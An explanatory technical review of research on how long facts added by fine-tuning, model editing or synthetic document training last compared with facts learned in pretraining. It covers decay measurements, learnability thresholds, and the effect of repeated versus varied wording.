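# Durability of fine-tuned facts compared with knowledge acquired during pretraining

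## How a language model learns a fact, and how its firmness is measured

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They learn most of their facts during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers can add facts later by training the model on more text or by directly changing some of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Facts added later tend to be less durable than facts learned in pretraining. They often fade when the model is trained further on something else, or fail to appear when a question is reworded. The reason is hard to isolate because the two kinds of fact usually differ in many ways.

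In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited one fact in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and tested whether it lasted through further training. The model originally completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft". After the edit, it answered "Apple" with near certainty. The researchers then trained the edited model on ordinary web text, leaving out any passage that contained the sentence's main words. Within two passes over this unrelated text, "Apple" had dropped out of the three most likely answers and "Intel" ranked first.

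### A fact as a prediction

Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of the Space Needle (subject), "is located in the city of" (relation) and Seattle (object). A prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the experimenter checks whether the model predicts the object. An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, for example from Microsoft to Apple. This format makes facts easy to count and swap, but it tests a fact in only one direction and leaves out whatever follows from it.

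A language model learns facts by learning to predict text, with no separate procedure for storing them. At each point in a training text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Training on "The Space Needle is in Seattle" raises the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in" and, to varying degrees, after similar openings. One training step on text that states the fact counts as one exposure.

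The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(t₁, …, tₙ) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and lower numbers mean less likely text. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL gave "Microsoft" a probability of 0.258, or a natural log-probability of about −1.4. The scale is useful mainly for answers the model no longer gives. Whether the correct answer has a probability of 0.01 or 0.00001, the model answers wrongly, but the logarithms are −4.6 and −11.5. A difference that large can be a remnant of earlier learning.

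### Where the prediction comes from

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. At every token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "in the city of" can draw on what earlier layers computed at "Space Needle". A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

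Ferrando and colleagues write the feed-forward step in a form that explains why many researchers regard it as a store of associations. In simplified notation:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ g(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the incoming vector, each kᵢ is a pattern to match against it, g is a simple nonlinear function, and each vᵢ is a vector that the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the match. The patterns work like keys in a lookup table, and the added vectors work like the entries. These layers hold about two thirds of a model's weights, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). The lookup table is an interpretation of the arithmetic and does not prove that a given fact is stored in a particular layer. Because all the layers add to one shared stream, later training can change an answer through weights that barely changed when the model first learned the fact.

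### Ways of adding a fact

The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion in midtraining, which applies the same next-token objective to more selective data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models, gives figures for the largest of 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in midtraining. During the first part of that midtraining, the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, falls to a tenth of its peak. Post-training comes last and prepares the model to follow instructions, hold conversations and use tools.

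Continued pretraining keeps the next-token objective but changes the corpus, typically to billions of tokens from one field such as programming or mathematics. It usually updates all the weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often of questions paired with answers, and may update the whole model or only part of it.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) determines which weights are trained and can be used with any of these datasets. It keeps the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to W. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a LoRA update of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, which restricts the changes training can make. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) finds that LoRA at its usual low ranks learns substantially less than full fine-tuning, which produces weight changes with 10 to 100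 times the rank of a typical LoRA setup.

Model editing tries to change a single fact. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng and colleagues, treats one feed-forward matrix as the lookup table described above. It first computes a key for the subject by averaging the matrix's input over about 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value vector that makes the model predict the new object without disturbing its general description of the subject. Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value, with as little effect as possible on other keys. MEMIT spreads such changes over several layers and can edit many facts at once. AlphaEdit, a related method, restricts the change to directions that should leave existing associations intact.

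Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) teaches a model a claim through ordinary text. A language model writes a large number of documents that all treat the claim as true, and the target model trains on them as if they were extra pretraining data. The standard recipe in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or some 20 million tokens. That is tiny beside Olmo 3's trillions, but probably far more text than pretraining devotes to most single facts, so a fact learned late may still have appeared often in training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, note that researchers commonly run SDF on a model that has already been post-trained, and their own SDF training uses a LoRA adapter.

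### Four tests of firmness

Retention is how much of a fact survives later training that does not mention it. Wen and Zhang measure it as the share of prompts for which the target is still the model's top answer, skipping over filler words such as "the". That is a pass-or-fail measure, and it can miss a long decline that happens to stop just short of changing the answer. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, instead follow the log-probability of a short target phrase:

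retained share after t steps = (ℓₜ − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ_before is the phrase's log-probability just before the first exposure, ℓ_peak is its highest value within 50 steps of the last exposure, and ℓₜ is its value t steps after that peak. A result of 1 means the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means it has lost all of it.

Measuring resistance to overwriting requires later training that contradicts the fact. An experimenter can count how many exposures to a rival answer it takes for the model to switch, or fix that number and measure how much probability the old answer keeps. A successful edit alone shows little about resistance. Wen and Zhang replaced all 50 of the pretraining facts they set out to edit, even though the model had favored each correct answer by a clear margin. However, they ran every edit until it succeeded.

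The third test is stability under rewording, which requires no further training. Meng and colleagues score edits on both the edited statement and a paraphrase of it, and one of their fine-tuning baselines scored above 90 percent on the statement but only 47 percent on the paraphrase. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, also test whether a model can draw conclusions from a fact. One of their invented facts is that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They ask for the fact directly, then ask how to turn solid Zorvathine liquid, and then ask whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A reply to the last question that repeats the melting behavior but doesn't conclude that the vessel would melt passes their lenient grading and fails their strict grading.

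Recoverability is whether a fact that the model has stopped giving can still be retrieved. A different prompt may bring the answer back, a brief reminder may restore it faster than it was first learned, or its log-probability may remain above the starting level. O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements later failed every question about a fact. In the median case, 69 percent of the original gain in the statement's log-probability remained. They caution that this is indirect evidence, since they did not show that the answers could be retrieved.

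A fact can easily do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose that someone fine-tunes a model on one repeated sentence, "The Pellow Museum is in Leeds", and the probability of "Leeds" after "The Pellow Museum is in" rises from 0.001 to 0.95. A round of training on film reviews lowers it to 0.80, so the fact does well on retention. But when a user asks which city's trams stop near the Pellow Museum, the model answers "Manchester", so the fact fails under rewording. Ten sentences placing the museum in York are then enough to make "York" the top answer, which suggests little resistance to overwriting. "Leeds" still has a probability of 0.05, so by the formula above the model keeps 57 percent of the original gain in log-probability, even though it no longer gives "Leeds" as its answer.

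Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose a broader standard called belief depth, meaning how far an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They check whether the model uses the fact in indirectly related tasks, whether it keeps its answer through long reasoning and argument, and whether its internal activations resemble those for facts it learned normally. The first check extends the rewording test. But arguing with a model does not change its weights, so a fact could survive argument and still fade in the next round of training.

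### What else differs between early and late facts

The two answers in the Windows Mobile case show how much can vary together.

| | "Microsoft", from pretraining | "Apple", from the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Unknown, probably many | One statement, optimized until the edit succeeded |
| Wording | Whatever variety the web text contained | One sentence pattern |
| Timing and learning rate | During the pretraining run and on its schedule | After pretraining, in a separate optimization |
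| Truth and fit | True, and consistent with related facts | False, and in conflict with the original answer |
| Weights changed | Potentially all of them | One matrix in one of 48 layers |

Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining facts last better because they come from varied wording and probably spread over many layers, whereas an edit relies on one expression and a few layers. That is plausible, but their two groups of facts differ on every row of the table, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Truth and fit could matter by themselves, since Slocum and colleagues find that even SDF leaves facts brittle when they contradict basic knowledge about the world. Timing also has an effect. Nutter and colleagues used the same documents to train the post-trained model directly and, separately, to train the earlier base model, then added the base model's weight change to the post-trained model.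 Both methods produced about equally strong belief in the documents' invented entities, but direct training did considerably more damage to the model's ability to tell other made-up entities from real ones.

Selection also complicates these comparisons, because researchers choose pretraining facts that the finished model already answers well. This excludes facts that the model learned and then forgot during pretraining. Facts learned later are included right after the model learns them, when its recall is strongest. Part of the apparent gap in durability could therefore come from comparing facts that the model has already retained through further training with facts that it has only just learned.

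A fair comparison has to vary one of these conditions while holding the others constant. Chang and colleagues come close for timing. They insert the same passages about invented subjects, on the same schedule, into a model at three points of its pretraining. Using invented subjects also removes most of the competition from answers the model learned earlier. O'Neill and colleagues similarly test wording by comparing repeated with varied statements of the same facts. However, wording was not the only difference in their comparison, because 24 steps on a repeated sentence moved the weights further overall than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger movements tend to cause more forgetting.

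## How facts build up and fade during pretraining

Chang and colleagues describe a now common account of how a model learns a fact during pretraining. Each exposure slightly raises the probability the model assigns to the fact, and this gain shrinks while the model trains on other text. The model learns the fact only if new exposures keep arriving before the earlier gain disappears. This account links what a model knows to how often each fact appears in its training data, so researchers can test it by counting exposures and measuring recall.

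### Invented facts in a resumed pretraining run

Chang and colleagues used OLMo, an open model whose developers released intermediate checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. They took the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights at three points, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, then restored the optimizer and learning-rate schedule and resumed pretraining. At set steps, they placed fictional passages at the start of some sequences in a batch. Each batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so each passage was a tiny part of the data in a step.

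GPT-4 wrote the 120 passages in the style of Wikipedia articles, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. Pretraining included 40 of the passages once, another 40 ten times in identical wording, and the other 40 ten times in a new wording each time, with 100 steps between exposures. After the first 1,000 steps, training continued for another 1,500 without the passages.

Each passage comes with 15 probes, which are sentences whose final phrase the model has to predict. Five memorization probes repeat sentences from the passage exactly. Five semantic probes reword those sentences but keep their endings. Five compositional probes require the model to combine information from different sentences. In the Mars example, one of these mentions diplomacy with the moons of Jupiter, and the model has to name the resulting agreement.

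The researchers call the jump that one exposure produces its effectivity. With ℓ as the log-probability of the missing phrase:

effectivity of an exposure = ℓ(peak after the exposure) − ℓ(just before it)

Retainability is the paper's term for the retained share defined earlier. Both measures use the peak within 50 steps of an exposure because the optimizer's momentum makes a batch keep changing the weights for some steps after the model processes it. By step 50, the batch's contribution to the momentum has fallen to about half a percent.

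On all three kinds of probe, the log-probability jumped after each exposure and then fell. The jumps were largest on memorization probes and smallest on compositional ones. Repeating a passage word for word produced bigger jumps than rewording it on every kind of probe, but those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two conditions were at a similar level. The first exposure to a passage had the largest effect, and later ones had smaller, roughly equal effects.

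The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but a model that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues conclude that extra pretraining data doesn't make a model learn facts faster. They suggest that the extra data helps because more facts appear often enough for the gains to accumulate.

### The decay law

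When Chang and colleagues plotted retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps, the points fell close to a straight line. The line explained more than 80 percent of the variation for memorization and semantic probes and more than 65 percent for compositional ones. They write the loss between two times as:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

R is retainability and a is the decay constant, with larger values meaning faster forgetting. Under this rule, the model loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Forgetting slows over time, as it also does in human forgetting curves.

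The paper calls this relationship a power law, but its equation describes logarithmic decay. In a power law, each tenfold increase in time would remove the same proportion of what remains, so retention would never reach zero. Logarithmic decay removes a fixed amount each time, so retention eventually does. The two curves can look alike over a short run, but the paper's main prediction depends on when retention reaches zero.

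Decay constants for the 7-billion-weight model were as follows:

| Probe and wording | 170B tokens | 500B tokens | 1.5T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization, verbatim | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Memorization, reworded | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Semantic, verbatim | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Semantic, reworded | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Compositional, verbatim | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Compositional, reworded | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

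Chang and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, but the figures in their appendix point to base 10. For verbatim memorization at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the line reaches zero at a log(tokens) value of 11.02. With natural logarithms, that would be about 61,000 tokens, far less than one batch, yet the gain lasted more than a thousand steps. In base 10, it is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. The decay constant is also consistent with base 10. At a loss of 0.25 per tenfold increase in time, a full gain takes about four such increases, or some 10,000 steps, to disappear.

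With the base known, the fitted lines can be converted into the share of the peak memorization gain that the model retains. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the estimated share after 100 steps is about 60 percent for verbatim text and 58 percent for reworded text. After 1,500 steps, it is 31 percent for verbatim text and 33 percent for reworded text. Rewording therefore made little difference within the period that the researchers observed. It makes a much larger difference when the lines are extrapolated, because the reworded line reaches zero after about 56,000 steps and the verbatim line after about 25,000.

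The benefit of rewording was also inconsistent. It lowered the decay constant in seven of the table's nine comparisons, but in the 1-billion-weight model at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, reworded passages faded slightly faster on memorization and semantic probes. O'Neill and colleagues found a far larger benefit in fine-tuning. When they replicated their result with a second set of invented facts, accuracy on earlier facts was 36.8 percent after varied examples and 2.9 percent after repeated statements.

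### The learnability threshold

If a gain disappears completely after τ training steps, and a fact recurs less often than every τ steps, the model loses the gain from each exposure before it sees the fact again. It therefore never accumulates enough probability to give the fact as its answer, however long pretraining continues. Chang and colleagues call this limit the learnability threshold and use it to explain why models know so little about obscure subjects.

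A simple calculation shows how it works. Suppose that a fact recurs every T steps, that each exposure adds the same amount e to its log-probability, and that the whole accumulated gain G then fades along the fitted line until the next exposure. For T below τ:

R(T) = a · log₁₀(τ / T)

G after the next exposure = R(T) · G + e

The gain stops growing at G = e / (1 − R(T)), when each new jump only replaces what has faded since the last one. If T is τ or more, R(T) is zero and the gain never exceeds a single jump.

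This example uses the verbatim memorization figures, a = 0.25 and τ = 25,000 steps. It assumes, for illustration, that the correct answer starts at a natural log-probability of −7 (a probability of 0.0009) and that each exposure raises the log-probability by 0.5.

A common fact that recurs every 5 steps keeps about 92 percent of its gain between exposures. The gain levels off at about 6.6, and the answer's probability then moves between roughly 0.42 and 0.70. Over a run of 1.5 trillion tokens, this fact would appear more than 70,000 times. A rare fact that recurs every 30,000 steps would appear about 12 times in the same run. The answer's probability would rise to 0.0015 after each exposure and fall back to 0.0009 before the next.

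A fact can recur more often than the threshold and still not become known. One that recurs every 1,000 steps, about 360 times in the run, keeps only 35 percent of its gain between exposures and peaks at a probability of 0.002. This result depends partly on the assumption that the whole gain fades together. If each exposure left a separate trace that faded on its own schedule, about 2.4 jumps' worth of gain would remain just before each new exposure, compared with 0.5 when the whole gain fades together, but the answer's probability would still be only about 0.003. Both versions have the same threshold, and both imply that most of the difference between known and unknown facts arises at recurrence rates well above that threshold.

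### Smaller batches

Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048. The individual jumps were larger, presumably because each passage made up more of the batch, but the gains faded faster. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the decay constant for memorization rose to 0.31 for both verbatim and reworded passages, so rewording no longer slowed forgetting.

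With smaller batches, the projected point at which verbatim memorization is completely forgotten fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a 37-fold drop. Most of the drop comes from each step covering a sixteenth as much text. Measured in steps, that point fell only from about 25,000 to 10,800. Tokens are still the more useful unit, because a fact's rarity depends on how much other text separates its appearances. The small-batch runs also reset the optimizer's state, which made the early steps unstable, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of batch size.

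This result is also relevant to fine-tuning, which generally uses much smaller batches than pretraining. Chang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, but if the same pattern holds there, a fact learned in fine-tuning would fade after less additional text than a pretraining fact with the same wording and number of exposures.

### How firm the threshold is

The researchers measured forgetting for 1,500 steps, about 6 billion tokens, and extrapolated the trend to 105 billion. Small errors grow over that distance. If retention at the end of the run had been five percentage points higher with the same slope, the projected limit would have been almost 60 percent higher. Published estimates of the limit for the 7-billion-parameter model range from about 72 billion tokens to more than a trillion, depending on the checkpoint, wording and probe. For reworded memorization in the 1-billion-parameter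 model, the estimate at the 500-billion-token checkpoint is only 13 billion.

The hard limit also depends on the shape of the curve. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, analyze a simple mathematical model in which every step removes a fixed proportion d of what the system has learned. For a pattern that appears with probability p at each step, with learning rate η, the expected strength settles at this fraction of its full value:

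(1 − d)ηp / [d + (1 − d)ηp]

A pattern for which learning and forgetting balance exactly keeps half its strength. A pattern ten times more common keeps 91 percent, and one ten times rarer keeps 9 percent. Rare patterns remain weak, but there is no cutoff frequency below which patterns stop accumulating. Gao and colleagues tested this on simple memories and a small network, not on language models, but their result shows that steady forgetting can favor frequent facts without the strict cutoff that the straight line produces.

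Chang and colleagues used invented facts, which let them control every exposure but removed the support that real facts get from related text. For example, an article about Seattle's skyline may strengthen the link between the Space Needle and Seattle without stating that the Space Needle is there. Other text can also contradict real facts. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the actual threshold probably varies between types of facts for such reasons. They measured only log-probabilities, so they did not establish how much the log-probability must rise before a model produces the right answer.

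Forgetting slowed at the last checkpoint, where the constant for verbatim memorization fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which had dropped to less than half its value at the middle checkpoint. When they trained all three checkpoints at the same fixed learning rate, the constants were 0.29, 0.30 and 0.35, so forgetting was fastest at the last one. The slowdown is therefore not good evidence that later facts last better.

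That check used the smaller batch, and with that batch the slower forgetting at the last checkpoint largely disappeared even when each checkpoint kept its original learning rate. The constants in those runs were 0.26, 0.31 and 0.30. The better evidence is that roughly doubling the learning rate at the last checkpoint raised the constant from 0.30 to 0.35, although the runs also treated the optimizer's state differently. A lower learning rate is a likely cause of the slower forgetting, but these experiments don't isolate its effect.

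Later work also qualifies the finding that an exposure has the same effect throughout training. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) inserted the same kind of fictional passages ten times while training OLMo checkpoints on biomedical abstracts or general web text. Later checkpoints learned the passages less well and lost more of their performance on standard tests. Kim and colleagues trained mainly at one fairly high learning rate, whereas Chang and colleagues resumed each checkpoint's own schedule, so the change of conditions may have hurt the later checkpoints more. Neither study found that a model gets better at learning facts during pretraining.

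Facts build up differently at the start of training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. The models quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall, but then hit a long plateau during which they could recall almost nothing about any individual. The plateau lengthened nearly in proportion to the number of people. Meanwhile, the models were developing the attention patterns needed to connect a name with its details, and the plateau vanished when the researchers supplied those patterns from a trained model. Exposures in this phase can therefore help a model learn how to recall facts without improving its recall of any particular one. Chang and colleagues' first checkpoint, at about 170 billion tokens, came too late to show this, although the smaller model's unstable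 results at that point suggest it had not fully settled.

### Exposure counts and recall

The projected threshold of 105 billion tokens corresponds to only about 14 evenly spaced exposures in a run of 1.5 trillion tokens. Studies that count exposures generally find that reliable recall takes far more exposures than that.

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted invented facts into pretraining data a controlled number of times, in varied wording, and tested recall with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was near chance with no exposures and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each additional exposure helped less than the one before.

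Studies of real text have found a similar pattern. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of each fact. When the models had to rank possible answers, they got 26 to 33 percent right for facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 79 to 89 percent for the rest. The counts are approximate because a sentence can mention both without stating the fact, and a model can learn the fact from sentences the method misses.

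Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this problem in *LMEnt* by also tracking pronouns and alternative names in Wikipedia. How often a subject and answer appeared together in the same passage predicted recall better than how often either appeared alone, and better than the number of page views. Even frequent facts were sometimes forgotten. Between checkpoints, the model stopped correctly answering 5.2 percent of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in the interval, while it newly learned 8 percent of those that had appeared only one to ten times. Both learning and forgetting were more common among frequent facts. The difference in forgetting may be partly arithmetic, since the model knew few rare facts and so had few to forget.

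Christoph and colleagues found that a larger model helps mainly with rarer facts, while Gottesman and colleagues found that it helps mainly with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages. The results may differ because the studies used different tests, and ranking possible answers is easier than producing one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models on invented facts and found that the models could consistently judge whether an answer was correct before they could state it themselves. Commercial models showed a similar pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, and reached reliable recall first on the most widely covered subjects. The number of exposures a fact needs therefore depends on what the model has to do with it.

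The number of exposures is also hard to interpret without the length of the run. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 million weights on invented biographies mixed with web text. After about 3,000 exposures to each biography, the model still recalled almost none of them. Those exposures were about 170 million tokens apart, whereas 1,024 exposures in Christoph and colleagues' 5 billion tokens come to one every 5 million. Part of the difference also comes from model size and from Gu and colleagues' test, which required the exact answer.

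Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity rather than forgetting. A small model can reduce its overall prediction error more by learning patterns in common web text than by storing rare facts. Once the facts are frequent enough, or the model is large enough, storing them becomes worthwhile and recall rises sharply. In their experiments, the minimum frequency needed to learn a fact was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, so doubling the size cut that frequency by a little more than half.

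Limited capacity and forgetting would produce many of the same results. Under either, training for longer at the same low rate of exposure does little, while concentrating exposures on fewer facts helps. When Gu and colleagues removed almost half the biographies from the training data of a 410-million-weight model, accuracy rose from near zero to 40 percent because each remaining biography appeared more often. Either explanation fits this result. But a gap of 170 million tokens between exposures is much shorter than any threshold that Chang and colleagues estimated for their larger models. Unless very small models forget far faster, the time between exposures can't fully explain the failure.

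In large published models, recall of a fact depends on both how often it appeared in training and the size of the model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and accurate. In 16 models of known size, the number of weights and the number of scholarly works on the topic together explained 60 percent of the variation in reference quality. Quality followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithms of both. Smith and colleagues suggest that facts interfere with one another when a model has to store them in overlapping directions, so frequent facts stand out and larger models have less interference. The number of works on a topic is only a rough proxy for exposure, because a larger literature also contains more distinct facts to learn.

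None of these correlations shows how long a fact would survive if the exposures stopped. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tracked single exposures in OLMo 2 and found that most of the trace each one leaves fades, though a snapshot taken at the end of training hides this loss. Frequency can also affect what a model learns later. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that, in continued pretraining, how often an entity appeared in the original training data was the strongest predictor of whether a model would acquire or retain updated facts about it. Recall of facts about frequent entities improved for a few passes through the new documents and then declined, while the models never learned some facts about rare ones.

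## Repeating one sentence or varying the wording

Texts that state the same fact are not equally useful for training, even though each counts as one exposure. A model can train on the same sentence hundreds of times, learn to complete it almost perfectly, and still fail a simple question about it. Varied wording helps a model use a fact in new contexts. Its effect on how long the fact lasts is less straightforward, because the wording of whatever the model learns next also matters.

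### Learning a sentence without the fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, demonstrated the problem using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in that order. The researchers pretrained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested them on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

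After 540 passes through a collection with one biography per person, a model with 124 million weights could predict the start of each detail with more than 99 percent accuracy, but it answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large had the same problem after 1,350 passes. Accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6 percent when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. Changing only the wording gave 41 percent, and shuffling the same six sentences into five different orders gave 70 percent.

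To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each detail from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. With a single biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. With five varied biographies, accuracy was nearly 100 percent as soon as the person's name had appeared.

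The first model had associated the employer with everything that came before it in the biography. In effect, it had learned that someone born on October 2, 1996, who grew up in Princeton and studied communications at MIT, works at Meta. A question that gives only the person's name lacks most of those cues. The model did better on birth dates, which came directly after the name in every biography, and answered 33 percent of those questions correctly.

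Besides rewording, mixing questions and answers into pretraining can also break this dependence. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this for about half of the people, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6 percent with only one biography per person. Rewording only some people's biographies also improved the model's answers about others whose biographies stayed the same.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) showed that even mechanical repetition can produce usable knowledge. The researchers taught pretrained models pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, which stood for a relation such as "mother". After 20 passes, a 1.5-billion-weight model correctly answered 36 percent of ordinary questions about the pairs. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on half of the pairs, using a single normally worded prompt for each relation. Accuracy on the remaining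 pairs reached 76 percent.

More repetition in the first stage even helped. For facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings after the second stage was 35 percent with three rote passes and 98 percent with 20. The format probably explains much of the difference from the biographies. Wu and colleagues put only the token between each subject and its answer, so the model had no birth date or university to rely on. Their models had also learned beforehand, from ordinary text, how people ask about mothers and authors. Repetition seems to do most harm when it ties the answer to surrounding text that later questions won't contain.

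### Twenty facts in a row

These experiments tested whether a model can use what it has learned, but not whether the knowledge survives further training. O'Neill and colleagues tested both. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights, on twenty invented facts. For each fact they trained a new LoRA adapter, then merged it into the model's weights before moving on to the next. Most of the facts contradicted common knowledge, including the one about the metal that melts when cooled.

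In one version of the experiment, the training data for each fact repeated a single statement in two fixed formats. In the other, the data consisted of 24 different examples that reworded the fact, asked and answered a question about it, described one of its consequences, or contrasted it with the ordinary rule. Both versions used 24 training steps per fact.

The gap between the lenient and strict grades described earlier shows how often a model states a fact without answering the question. After training on one fact, the gap was 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 points with varied examples. The results were similar in a model with 8 billion weights and in the smaller model when the researchers updated all its weights instead of using LoRA.

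Some of the varied examples described consequences of the fact, which might have revealed the kind of conclusion the test required. O'Neill and colleagues checked this by training on 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. With 192 training steps in both conditions, the gap was 5.4 points after training on these prompts and 27.4 points after training on the repeated statement. The extra steps did not consistently help the model trained on the repeated statement answer questions that required applying the fact, so too little training did not explain the earlier result.

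The difference was larger after the model had learned all twenty facts in sequence. Its strict accuracy on the first nineteen was then 1 percent with repeated statements and 46 percent with varied examples. The replication with other facts, described earlier, found a similar difference.

Varied questions alone did not produce the full benefit. O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains a model to match the predictions of a copy that has the fact in its prompt. They used the same 24 questions but not the written answers. Accuracy on earlier facts was 13 percent when the copy generated the training answers in advance, and 27 or 31 percent, depending on the variant, when the model trained on its own answers. Across 15 combinations of data, training method and type of weight update, models with a larger gap between lenient and strict accuracy after one fact tended to retain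 less after twenty (rank correlation −0.68).

### The wording of later facts

In the sequence of twenty, each version used the same kind of data throughout. The result therefore can't show whether a fact lasts because of how the model learned it or because of how the model learned the facts that followed. O'Neill and colleagues separated the two by teaching one fact and then ten more, and choosing repeated or varied data independently for the first fact and the later ten. They did this for 24 different first facts, with three training runs each. Strict accuracy on the first fact at the end was as follows:

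| First fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varying the wording of the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by an average of 37.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Varying the wording of the first fact itself had no clear effect, changing accuracy by −2.4 points (95 percent confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1). The benefit of varying the later facts did not clearly depend on how the first fact was taught.

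These figures are final scores, so they don't show how much the model lost from its starting point. In the single-fact tests, varied examples gave higher strict accuracy on questions that required using the fact, when measured immediately after training. If that was also true here, the varied facts started higher and finished at about the same level, so they lost more. Varied wording would then have made the facts more useful at first but not more durable.

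This seems to conflict with the pretraining results of Chang and colleagues, who generally found that models forgot reworded passages somewhat more slowly than repeated ones. But their experiment corresponds to only one part of the crossed experiment. They varied the wording of the passages they inserted, then always continued training on ordinary pretraining text, never on other repeated statements. Because ordinary text is varied, their setting is closer to the right-hand column of the table.

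The two results on a fact's own wording are fairly compatible. Chang and colleagues found a small effect over the period they observed, and a small benefit also fits within the interval O'Neill and colleagues report. The studies also used different measures. The pretraining study tracked a share of the gain in log-probability, while the fine-tuning study counted correct answers.

Repeating the earlier material does matter in another setting. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, found that a model trained about eight times on each of 579 mathematical solutions fell from 95.4 to 86.0 percent accuracy after unrelated training, while a model given a new solution to the same problems each time lost no accuracy. In both cases, the unrelated training continued on the same LoRA adapter. When Sheikh instead merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one, as O'Neill and colleagues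 did after every fact, the repeated solutions no longer caused a loss in that stage. Whether repetition makes earlier learning fragile may therefore depend partly on how developers apply successive updates.

### How later facts can hide earlier ones

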